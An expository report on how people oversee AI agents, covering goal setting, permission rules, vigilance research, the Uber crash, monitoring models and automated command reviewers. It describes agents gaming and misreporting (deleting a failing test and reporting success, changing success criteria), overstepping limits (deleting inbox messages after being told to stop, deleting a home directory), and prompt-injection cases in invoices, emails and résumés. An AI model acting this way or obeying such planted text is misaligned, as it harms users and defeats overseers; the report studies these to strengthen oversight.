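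People also differ in what they want from the same task. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 invented users, who requested 74 computer tasks in their own words. Across nine agents, including ones running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average task completion fell from 0.69 with the original wording to 0.44 with the users' wording. Even when an agent completed everything, the simulated users gave it the top rating only 63% of the time. Some of the apparent failures were cases where the agent did what the user wanted. For example, a cautious user asked the agent to stop before sending an offer, and the benchmark marked the task as failed because it stopped. Real people might have judged the results differently.

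Better models may remove most of these failures, so the case for human goal setting should not depend on them. Suppose an agent predicts the shop owner's choices correctly 99 times out of 100. The only way to check that figure is to ask her, so her choices are still the standard for judging the predictions. She can also change her mind, and a prediction based on her past choices will then be wrong until she tells the agent.

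Designers of permission systems face the same problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users control agents. Five of them predict a user's permissions from context without asking the user. In one of the paper's examples, some people want a specialist travel agency to have their passport details, and others never want the details shared. Either group could say "Book my trip", so the request alone doesn't show whether the agent may share them.

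For small, reversible matters, such as the wording of an apology, the owner may reasonably let the agent guess. She still has authority over that goal without making the choice herself, as long as she can find out what the agent guessed and overrule it.

### When people choose badly

Even people who know what they want may set goals badly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, who struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed and to put complex goals into words. One reported having about 15 seconds to write a prompt, which leaves little time to work out what a program should do in every case. People also forget to revisit goals. A manager may tell an agent to cut delivery costs, and the agent may still be cutting them a year later, when late parcels have become the bigger problem.

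This is a good reason to help people with their goals. An agent could point out that two of the manager's goals conflict, or that the facts behind one have changed. Companies already deal with forgetful and careless managers by setting expiry dates on budgets, requiring second signatures and scheduling reviews, and they could apply the same checks to an agent's goals. In most of these cases the goal is bad by the manager's own standards or the company's, so any correction still has to be based on what the manager or the company wants.

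The harder problem is that agents can go from helping people set goals to doing it in their place. A manager who accepts every goal her agent drafts is still formally in charge, but the agent is setting the goals. If the goals are sensible, this could go on for years before anyone notices.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that receives an incomplete request can ask about the gap, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice that anything is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into these three categories. Asking seems the safest, but it interrupts someone and may stop the work until they answer, and people lose patience with an agent that asks too much.

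Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish four kinds of missing information:

- **Goal:** "Write the summary" doesn't say for whom or how long.
- **Constraint:** "Book a reasonable flight" gives no budget.
- **Input:** "Use the latest dataset" doesn't say which one or where it is.
- **Context:** "Send the report to the team" assumes the agent knows which team.

Researchers deleted details from tasks that agents could otherwise do. On one set of tasks, five models had completed 87% to 100% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. With one detail missing, this fell to between 45% and 61%, and letting the agents question a simulated user recovered 11 to 32 percentage points. Vague wording could be worse than an omission, because a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to guess confidently, while leaving the detail out entirely sometimes prompted them to ask.

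The timing of an answer also matters, especially for goals. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points during their work. On one benchmark, agents that never learned the goal succeeded on 40% of tasks, and agents that knew it from the start succeeded on 80%. Success was 78% when agents learned the goal 10% of the way through, but 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. By 70%, learning it no longer helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as the location of a file, helped until about halfway. The samples for each kind of information were small, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that misunderstands the goal does the wrong work from the first step, while one that lacks a file can work on other parts of the task.

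Gulati and colleagues watched three models work freely, and none asked questions at the best time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Those models date from late 2025, but newer ones still ask many of the wrong questions. In Li and colleagues' tests, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

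A person therefore can't rely on the agent to point out every gap in a goal. Having the agent restate the goal before it starts takes little effort and catches some misunderstandings when correcting them helps most, but it won't catch everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, uses tasks with missing or contradictory details that emerge only as the agent explores. Somebody also has to be available to answer questions that come up during the work. Scale AI found that training improved a model's judgment about when to ask, and that the improvement carried over to other kinds of task.

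### Why people reject plans

People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission requests by reflex. The company was justifying a switch to automated review, so it had a reason to present permission prompts as a weak safeguard.

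The gap fits the idea that goals are where people have the most to contribute. A shop manager can tell whether a plan does what she wants, even if she has no idea whether a shell command is safe. But there are several duller explanations:

- Most commands are routine, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them.
- People use rejection to refine a plan. Someone who turns down two drafts and accepts the third has a rejection rate of 67%, though there may have been nothing wrong with the first two except that she preferred something else. Park and colleagues' developers worked this way, revising with the agent until they were satisfied.
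- A person who has just asked for a plan is waiting to read it, while a permission prompt often interrupts other work.
- Turning down a bad plan can save hours, so it is worth more thought than a single command.

The figures are decent evidence that people steer agents at the planning stage. They don't measure how many bad plans people catch, because nobody knows how many of the accepted 61% were bad. To find out, researchers would have to plant flaws in plans and count how many people catch.

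### Rules written in advance

A standing rule is a goal or limit that a person sets once for many future actions. Developers write these rules in instruction files that the agent reads at the start of each task, and some of these files list things it must never delete. The person keeps authority only if something enforces the rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop.

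Software can enforce some limits outside the agent. Claude Code's automated reviewer has "hard deny" rules for actions it should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside site, and companies can add their own. Users can also write rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had done so. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. While automated review is on, Anthropic now overrides the broadest of these rules, even though users chose them.

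In August 2026 Yan tested whether ordinary users could protect themselves better by writing rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and spending. It attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, and a second decided only on those that an automated reviewer escalated. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

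| | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least of the excess. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

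The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants had to decide on 199 of the 245 excess actions, and they approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excess action without interfering with the assigned tasks, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

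The choice was reasonable for people who didn't know what was coming. "Never spend money" would also have blocked the taxi to the airport, and participants could not choose a narrower rule such as "spend up to $50 on transport". They also weren't risking their own money or messages. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison, although the gap was slightly larger among participants assigned at random. The study is fairly good evidence against broad rules with an easy middle option, but it did not test narrower rules.

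Yan separates what the task authorized from what the participant preferred. Someone who approved the lounge pass may have wanted it, in which case she was entitled to change the goal midway. But participants also approved 24 of 56 excess actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Some may have reconsidered, and others may have stopped reading. Either way, individual approvals can gradually expand a goal without anyone deciding to expand it.

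### Plans that don't bind, and steps that add up

An agent can get approval for a good plan and then do something else. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues judged finished work largely by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said of the steps between the plan and the finished work, "I don't care what it does". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite this habit in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as one of the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

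The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and agents have improved since. But the developers in Park and colleagues' more recent threads still described agents that changed the success criteria or added work nobody had requested. In long sessions, some agents built each fix on their own earlier assumptions and drifted from the plan. After approving a plan, a supervisor still has to compare the result with it. In the tax repair, a plan that includes "all existing tests pass, unchanged" gives her something definite to check.

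An agent can also break a limit through steps that are each allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files and the file name looks harmless, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

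Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge such requests, half of which broke the user's limits. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden actions. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. A display that connected the relevant steps, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, reduced it to 24%. That last improvement could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. The display made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Real violations are also much rarer than one in two, so people would probably be less alert.

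The researchers also built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. When it was used to block actions, the number of forbidden actions a small agent carried out in 120 runs fell from 52 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. But the monitor depended on the user's stated limit. Without that instruction, it caught 30 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, instead of 69, and its false alarms tripled. Software could trace the invoice rows into report.csv, but sending them was a violation only because the user had asked for summary totals.

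## Watching for anomalies

Once somebody has set limits on an agent's work, a person or a system has to notice when the agent breaks them. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they often get worse when the thing they are watching usually works. They therefore have more reason to hand over anomaly detection than any other oversight function, as long as somebody keeps testing the system that does it.

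### Why people miss rare events

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they started to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, published in 1948, in which participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one small step per second. Twelve times in each half hour it took a double step, and participants pressed a key whenever they saw one.

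Mackworth's observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each half hour after that. They also became slower to respond. Researchers call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that shorter watch periods, breaks and feedback all helped, and that amphetamines helped for a while.

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, while an agent's log stays on the screen. Radiologists and airport screeners can also look at each image for as long as they choose, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Even without a time limit, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation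 and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The usual explanation for this rare-target effect is that people stop looking too soon. Someone who has found nothing in the last 200 bags spends less time on the next one. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research which found that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in experienced radiologists and US airport screeners, so training doesn't remove it.

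Serious misbehavior by agents is about as rare as the targets in these experiments, or rarer. Around 2% of Zhang's coding sessions contained a severe misreport, and a single session can include hundreds of actions, so a supervisor who reads every log will rarely come across serious misbehavior.

### Automation that usually works

Supervisors also oversee a machine that is nearly always right, which can lead to automation complacency, or checking a machine less because it has been reliable. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine dealt with system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed.

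The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than the others. Constant reliability seems to have made people check less, even when it was low.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So complacency seems to depend on having other work to do. An engineer supervising an agent nearly always has other work, because the agent is there to free her time. If her company takes that work away so that she can concentrate, her job becomes much like watching Mackworth's dial.

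People also tend to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied it for NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

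The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions on other occasions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But companies keep a person beside a machine to handle the cases it gets wrong, and in those cases students with the aid did much worse than those without it.

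In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring, and found no significant difference in how many events they missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training) but missed just as many events.

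The participants were students with nothing at stake, and the second member of each pair was also doing arithmetic. Still, the results give reason to doubt that adding a second supervisor would halve the number of misses, since each supervisor may leave the checking to the other.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) examined why people follow bad advice. In earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system, between 21% and 75% of participants had accepted a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking all the readings that would have exposed it. Manzey and colleagues found two further causes in their own experiments. Some participants saw the contradictory readings but discounted them, and others looked at the readings without taking them in. So showing a supervisor the evidence does not guarantee that it will affect her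 decision.

### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

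Uber had restricted the system's emergency braking, partly to avoid false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

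The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. Watching television is a worse lapse than a drifting mind, but the investigators also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though its occasional reviews had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures.

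About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per vehicle to one. The NTSB considered this the loss of a safeguard, which seems to conflict with Skitka's finding that a second person made no difference. But Skitka's pairs did the same monitoring job together, while Uber's second operator had recorded observations so that the driver could keep looking at the road. A second operator would also have noticed the television show. A second person may be more useful for taking over some of the first person's work, or for watching that person, than for watching the same machine.

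After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator. It also installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

### When an agent turns against its user

The people who supervise AI agents usually have more than a few seconds to react, but they don't seem to notice much more. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people realize that an attacker has manipulated their agent. The 303 participants were recruited online, and most used AI daily or frequently. Each did three of nine realistic tasks with an agent's help. In one task, they chose the best job candidate while a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's ranking. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak private information and delete the evidence.

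Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Among those who saw only a one-time disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". A reminder beside every response raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious raised it to 25%. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack.

Most people missed the attacks by any of the paper's counts, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The paper's text reports about 100 people in each group, while its tables list 183 in the first and 60 in each of the others. The paper also counts 85 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, so the lower percentages may refer to single tasks instead of people.

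The participants were trying to finish their tasks, and nobody had asked them to look for attacks. One said they were "more focused on solving problems" than on risk alerts. The experiment is therefore a fair test of ordinary users, who delegate tasks to get them done, but a poor test of trained supervisors.

The interrupting alert worked best where people could check the output quickly. It raised detection from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task and from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task. In the travel task, where the agent had inflated a competitor's price, detection rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An alert evidently helps little if the person then needs ten minutes to find out whether something is wrong. Some people who missed the attacks took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and trusted it more as a result.

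Li and colleagues also report that, under the disclaimer, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of other users. If the tables have the group sizes right, that is roughly five people out of 69 and 11 out of 114, so the difference could easily be chance, but expertise didn't appear to help. People who had felt sure they could spot problems with AI also did no better than people who hadn't.

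### Models that watch, people who follow up

Agent developers increasingly leave routine monitoring to models. A monitoring model reads the record of an agent's actions, sometimes including its written reasoning, for signs that the agent has exceeded its instructions or hidden something. It passes most activity and flags the rest for a person to investigate. Some monitors work live and can block an action, while others read the record afterward.

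A model suits this job because it can read the ten-thousandth log as thoroughly as the first, and a company can run as many copies as it needs. People then have far less to read. Reviewing the more than 20,000 agent decisions that Anthropic's monitors blocked in August 2026 would take about 700 hours at two minutes each, or full-time work for four to five people that month.

How much people have to read depends mainly on the monitor's false-alarm rate. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad and the monitor catches 90% of the bad ones. Out of a million actions, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones, along with some of the 999,900 good ones.

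| | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Alarms to read per true one | 112 | 12 |
| Reading time at two minutes each | 336 hours | 36 hours |

In the symbols of the expected-cost formula (base rate *p*, miss rate *m*, false-alarm rate *f*), the number of alarms a person reads per true one is

*1 + (1 − p)·f / (p·(1 − m))*

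Catching more bad actions hardly reduces this burden. If the first monitor caught 99% of them instead of 90%, people would still read 102 alarms for each true one.

False alarms also affect how well people read. At the 1% rate, fewer than one alarm in 100 is true, so the reader is searching for targets about as rare as those in Wolfe's hardest condition. If she also misses 30%, the company catches only 63 of the 100 bad actions, although its monitor flagged 90. At the 0.1% rate, about 8% of alarms are true, and she has more reason to keep looking. After enough false alarms, people may give up on a monitor. *Humans and Automation* says this often happens when designers ignore the base rate in setting an alarm's sensitivity.

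The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it would miss more real problems. It may be better to have a second, more capable model check the flagged cases before a person sees them. That helps only if the second model's mistakes differ from the first's. If both flag the same harmless command, the person still gets the false alarm.

Outside testing in October 2026 found gaps in this kind of monitoring. A lack of alerts may therefore mean that the agents behaved well, that the monitor cannot detect what they did wrong, or that it did not receive data on some of their activity. Somebody has to test the monitor to find out which explanation is correct.

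Reading a random sample of the unflagged work is a fair way to test the monitor, but it is slow. In the example, the monitor missed 10 bad actions among about 990,000 unflagged actions, so a person would have to read roughly 99,000 of them to expect to find one.

Planting bad actions is much quicker. If testers plant 200 and the monitor flags 180, it probably catches between 86% and 94% of actions like those. Testers should also check that every agent's activity reaches the monitor, and try to evade it, as a misbehaving agent might. They can use other agents to produce the test cases. But someone responsible for neither the agent nor the monitor should decide what to test and what counts as a pass, so that the company doesn't rely on the monitor's builders to find their own mistakes.

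### Unfamiliar failures

A common argument for keeping people on watch is that they can recognize a failure nobody anticipated, while an automated monitor finds only what its designers thought of. The Tempe crash seems to support this. Uber's system made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although any driver knows that people do this and Uber's operators had regularly encountered jaywalkers. Skitka's students who worked without the aid also caught 97% of the events it missed.

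Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Skitka's students had practiced on the same kinds of events they had to detect, so the events were familiar. In Tempe, another machine might have done as well as an attentive driver. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two could interfere. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. This supports having a second checker that works differently from the first, but that checker does not have to be human.

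There is also direct evidence that people miss inconspicuous, unfamiliar failures. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of experiments, mostly with pilots in simulators. In one from 1968, pilots missed five of 216 failures in which the autopilot slowly steered off course, but 39 of 216 in which it stopped controlling the aircraft. Gawron also cites an argument that operators make errors when their idea of how a system works doesn't match reality, which is likely when they have never imagined the failure. The people in Li and colleagues' experiment were also facing a new kind of failure, and few recognized it.

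Monitors that use language models can now flag something because it looks odd, even if no rule describes it. Their ability to catch failures no one has anticipated is hard to measure, because testers can only plant failures they can think of.

People still have one clear advantage, which is that they know things that are not in the record. An engineer may know that the shop's biggest sale starts at midnight, which makes even a harmless-looking update at 11 p.m. too risky. She doesn't need to watch the agent all day to use that knowledge. The company can send her the actions that affect the checkout, or tell the agent about the sale. The company should also give customers and colleagues an easy way to report strange results, since they often notice problems without looking for them. For example, customers who checked their receipts could have spotted the double sales tax before any monitor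 did.

### Helping people watch better

People will still have to watch something, even if it's only the monitor's alarms. The easiest way to help them is to shorten each watch. Mackworth's participants got worse after the first half hour, and complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the flight simulator, so a company might have people read alarms for half an hour at a time and then switch to another task. Shorter watches won't do much about the rare-target effect, which depends on how rarely targets appear.

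Planted test cases are meant to make up for the rarity of real anomalies. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the weapons. This measures how many weapons screeners miss, which nobody could learn from real bags alone. It also gives screeners something to find, but the evidence that this improves their searching is mixed.

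*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's team tried to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly, having two people search together, and adding a second kind of target that appeared often. The only one that helped was inserting occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. For breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials "does not improve sensitivity over double screening", in which two readers examine each scan.

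A false alarm does less harm when a person is reviewing a monitor's alarms than when it sends a patient for a biopsy, so the bursts may be worth trying there. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 alarms contain about nine true ones. Adding 100 planted cases would raise the share of alarms that show bad actions from about 1% to 10%, while giving the reviewer only a tenth more to read. The planted cases have to look real, or the reviewer will learn to recognize them instead of the real bad actions. They should also exist only as log entries, so that testing the reviewer doesn't involve actual harm, such as deleting a customer database.

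Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996, again with a flight simulator. Participants watched an automated engine monitor while steering and managing fuel, and at first they caught few of its failures. Some then monitored the engine themselves for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established way to prevent complacency.

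The evidence conflicts on whether people notice a failure sooner if they are doing the work themselves at the time. Gawron describes experiments by Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens in which people controlling a simple tracking task noticed failures sooner than people watching a machine do it. But in a 1977 study, 15 professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft took longer to notice failures in whatever they were flying by hand, and those were the only failures they missed. One explanation is that controlling something gives people useful clues about it, but they need enough spare attention to notice them.

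This suggests that an engineer who supervises coding agents should occasionally make a repair herself, from start to finish, when nothing else is urgent. That would refresh her sense of what normal work looks like and give her some practice. Sharing a difficult repair with an agent under time pressure might only distract her. These are extrapolations from cockpit tasks, and a company could check them by comparing how many planted errors she catches before and after doing some work by hand.

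Training can also include failures. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen the aid go wrong were less likely to verify its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behavior more than a run of correct advice did. If a new supervisor watches an agent delete a failing test and report success in a rehearsal, where she can see exactly how it happened, she may check the next passing result more carefully.

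## Authorizing actions

With an approval prompt, nobody has to find the action in a long log. People can still miss anomalies, though, because the prompt often leaves out what they need to know and they stop reading after enough prompts. Automated reviewers can take over most of these decisions, but they also let through actions that a well-informed person might refuse.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

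Suppose the agent repairing the shop's sales tax code needs to rebuild the program. It proposes a command, and the software that runs the agent checks it against a list of rules. If no rule allows or blocks the command, the engineer sees a prompt with the command and buttons to allow or refuse it. If she allows it, the command runs and the agent reads the output. If she refuses, the agent usually looks for another way.

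An engineer who approves a command authorizes everything it does, even though she sees only the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes a routine build command in a project that contains a malicious software package. During the build, the package reads the user's private login key and changes her system settings, but the prompt shows only the build command. An agent's own mistakes can be just as hard to see. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory.

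To answer the prompt well, the engineer would need to know what the command will change, delete or send, whether that fits her request, and whether she can undo it. She knows her request, but the prompt rarely includes the rest. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and 207 of them described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, 40% involved an unrecoverable loss. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so the share of unrecoverable losses among all mistakes is probably lower.

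Developers cope with permission requests by reading them selectively. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about these requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true figure may be higher because people don't always notice their own habits.

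### Can people stop a dangerous command?

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so this rate can't show how carefully people read the prompts. Measuring that requires a command that everyone agrees is dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that planted one.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer.

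The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, which resembles the vigilance decrement. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

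The 13.6% figure is probably too low for an engineer guarding her own company's database. The testers had no stake in the code and could reasonably assume that nothing they approved in a test environment would do damage. The commands were planted, so they may not resemble the mistakes agents make, and Anthropic sells the product that did better.

The most important missing number is the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier measured a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 of its employees' real actions, so the reviewer probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything, but that test used an earlier version of the reviewer and different actions. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. False alarms could equally explain those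 blocks. At a rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, where participants who were asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the ones that went beyond their tasks. They had only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and answering them was their only job. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants also had more reason to pay attention. They also took an action's consequences into account. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. How well people authorize actions evidently depends a good deal on what the prompts say and how many there are.

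Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

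This comparison has no planted commands or indifferent testers, but users chose their own mode. If cautious users keep manual approval for their riskiest work, manual approval will look more dangerous than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if the mode were no safer.

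The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but an automated reviewer probably stops more dangerous commands than a person answering routine prompts all day. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, so for many users the alternative to an automated reviewer is no review at all.

### What a second check adds

A cautious company might use both, so that a person looks at whatever the automated reviewer allows. The value of this second check depends on how many of the reviewer's misses the person catches. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer missed 116 commands and people refused six of those:

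*6 / 116 = 5.2%*

People and the reviewer tend to miss the same dangerous commands. People refused only six of the 116 that the reviewer missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. If their errors had been unrelated to the reviewer's, people would have refused about 16, and the chance of their refusing six or fewer would have been under 1%. The overlap is probably because both were judging the text of a command, and some dangerous commands look harmless from the text alone. Fatigue doesn't explain it, because the reviewer's misses were no more common late in a session.

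Together, the person and the reviewer stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the reviewer had allowed, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds per prompt.

Letting people overrule the reviewer without telling them why it objected could be even worse. The testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 commands that it blocked. If every blocked command went to a person as an ordinary prompt, and people behaved like these testers, the combination would stop only 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%), slightly fewer than people alone would stop.

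In a milder case from Yan's experiment, a model chose which actions to escalate to one group of participants. It escalated all seven excessive actions, but the participants approved 46% of them, so only about 54% were blocked.

Claude Code avoids some of this by returning a blocked action to the agent, with the reason, instead of to the user. The agent then usually finds a safer route or asks for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the program goes back to manual approval, or stops if no one is there to ask. The person who takes over needs to know about the blocks, because they show that the agent has repeatedly tried things it shouldn't.

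### How automated reviewers decide

Claude Code has started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

The reviewer checks only some actions. As Anthropic described the design, actions that only read or search run without its approval, as do edits to files inside the project, which people can review through version control, software that records every change. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to the reviewer, a model that works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no and errs toward blocking. A slower stage reasons about whatever the fast one flagged.

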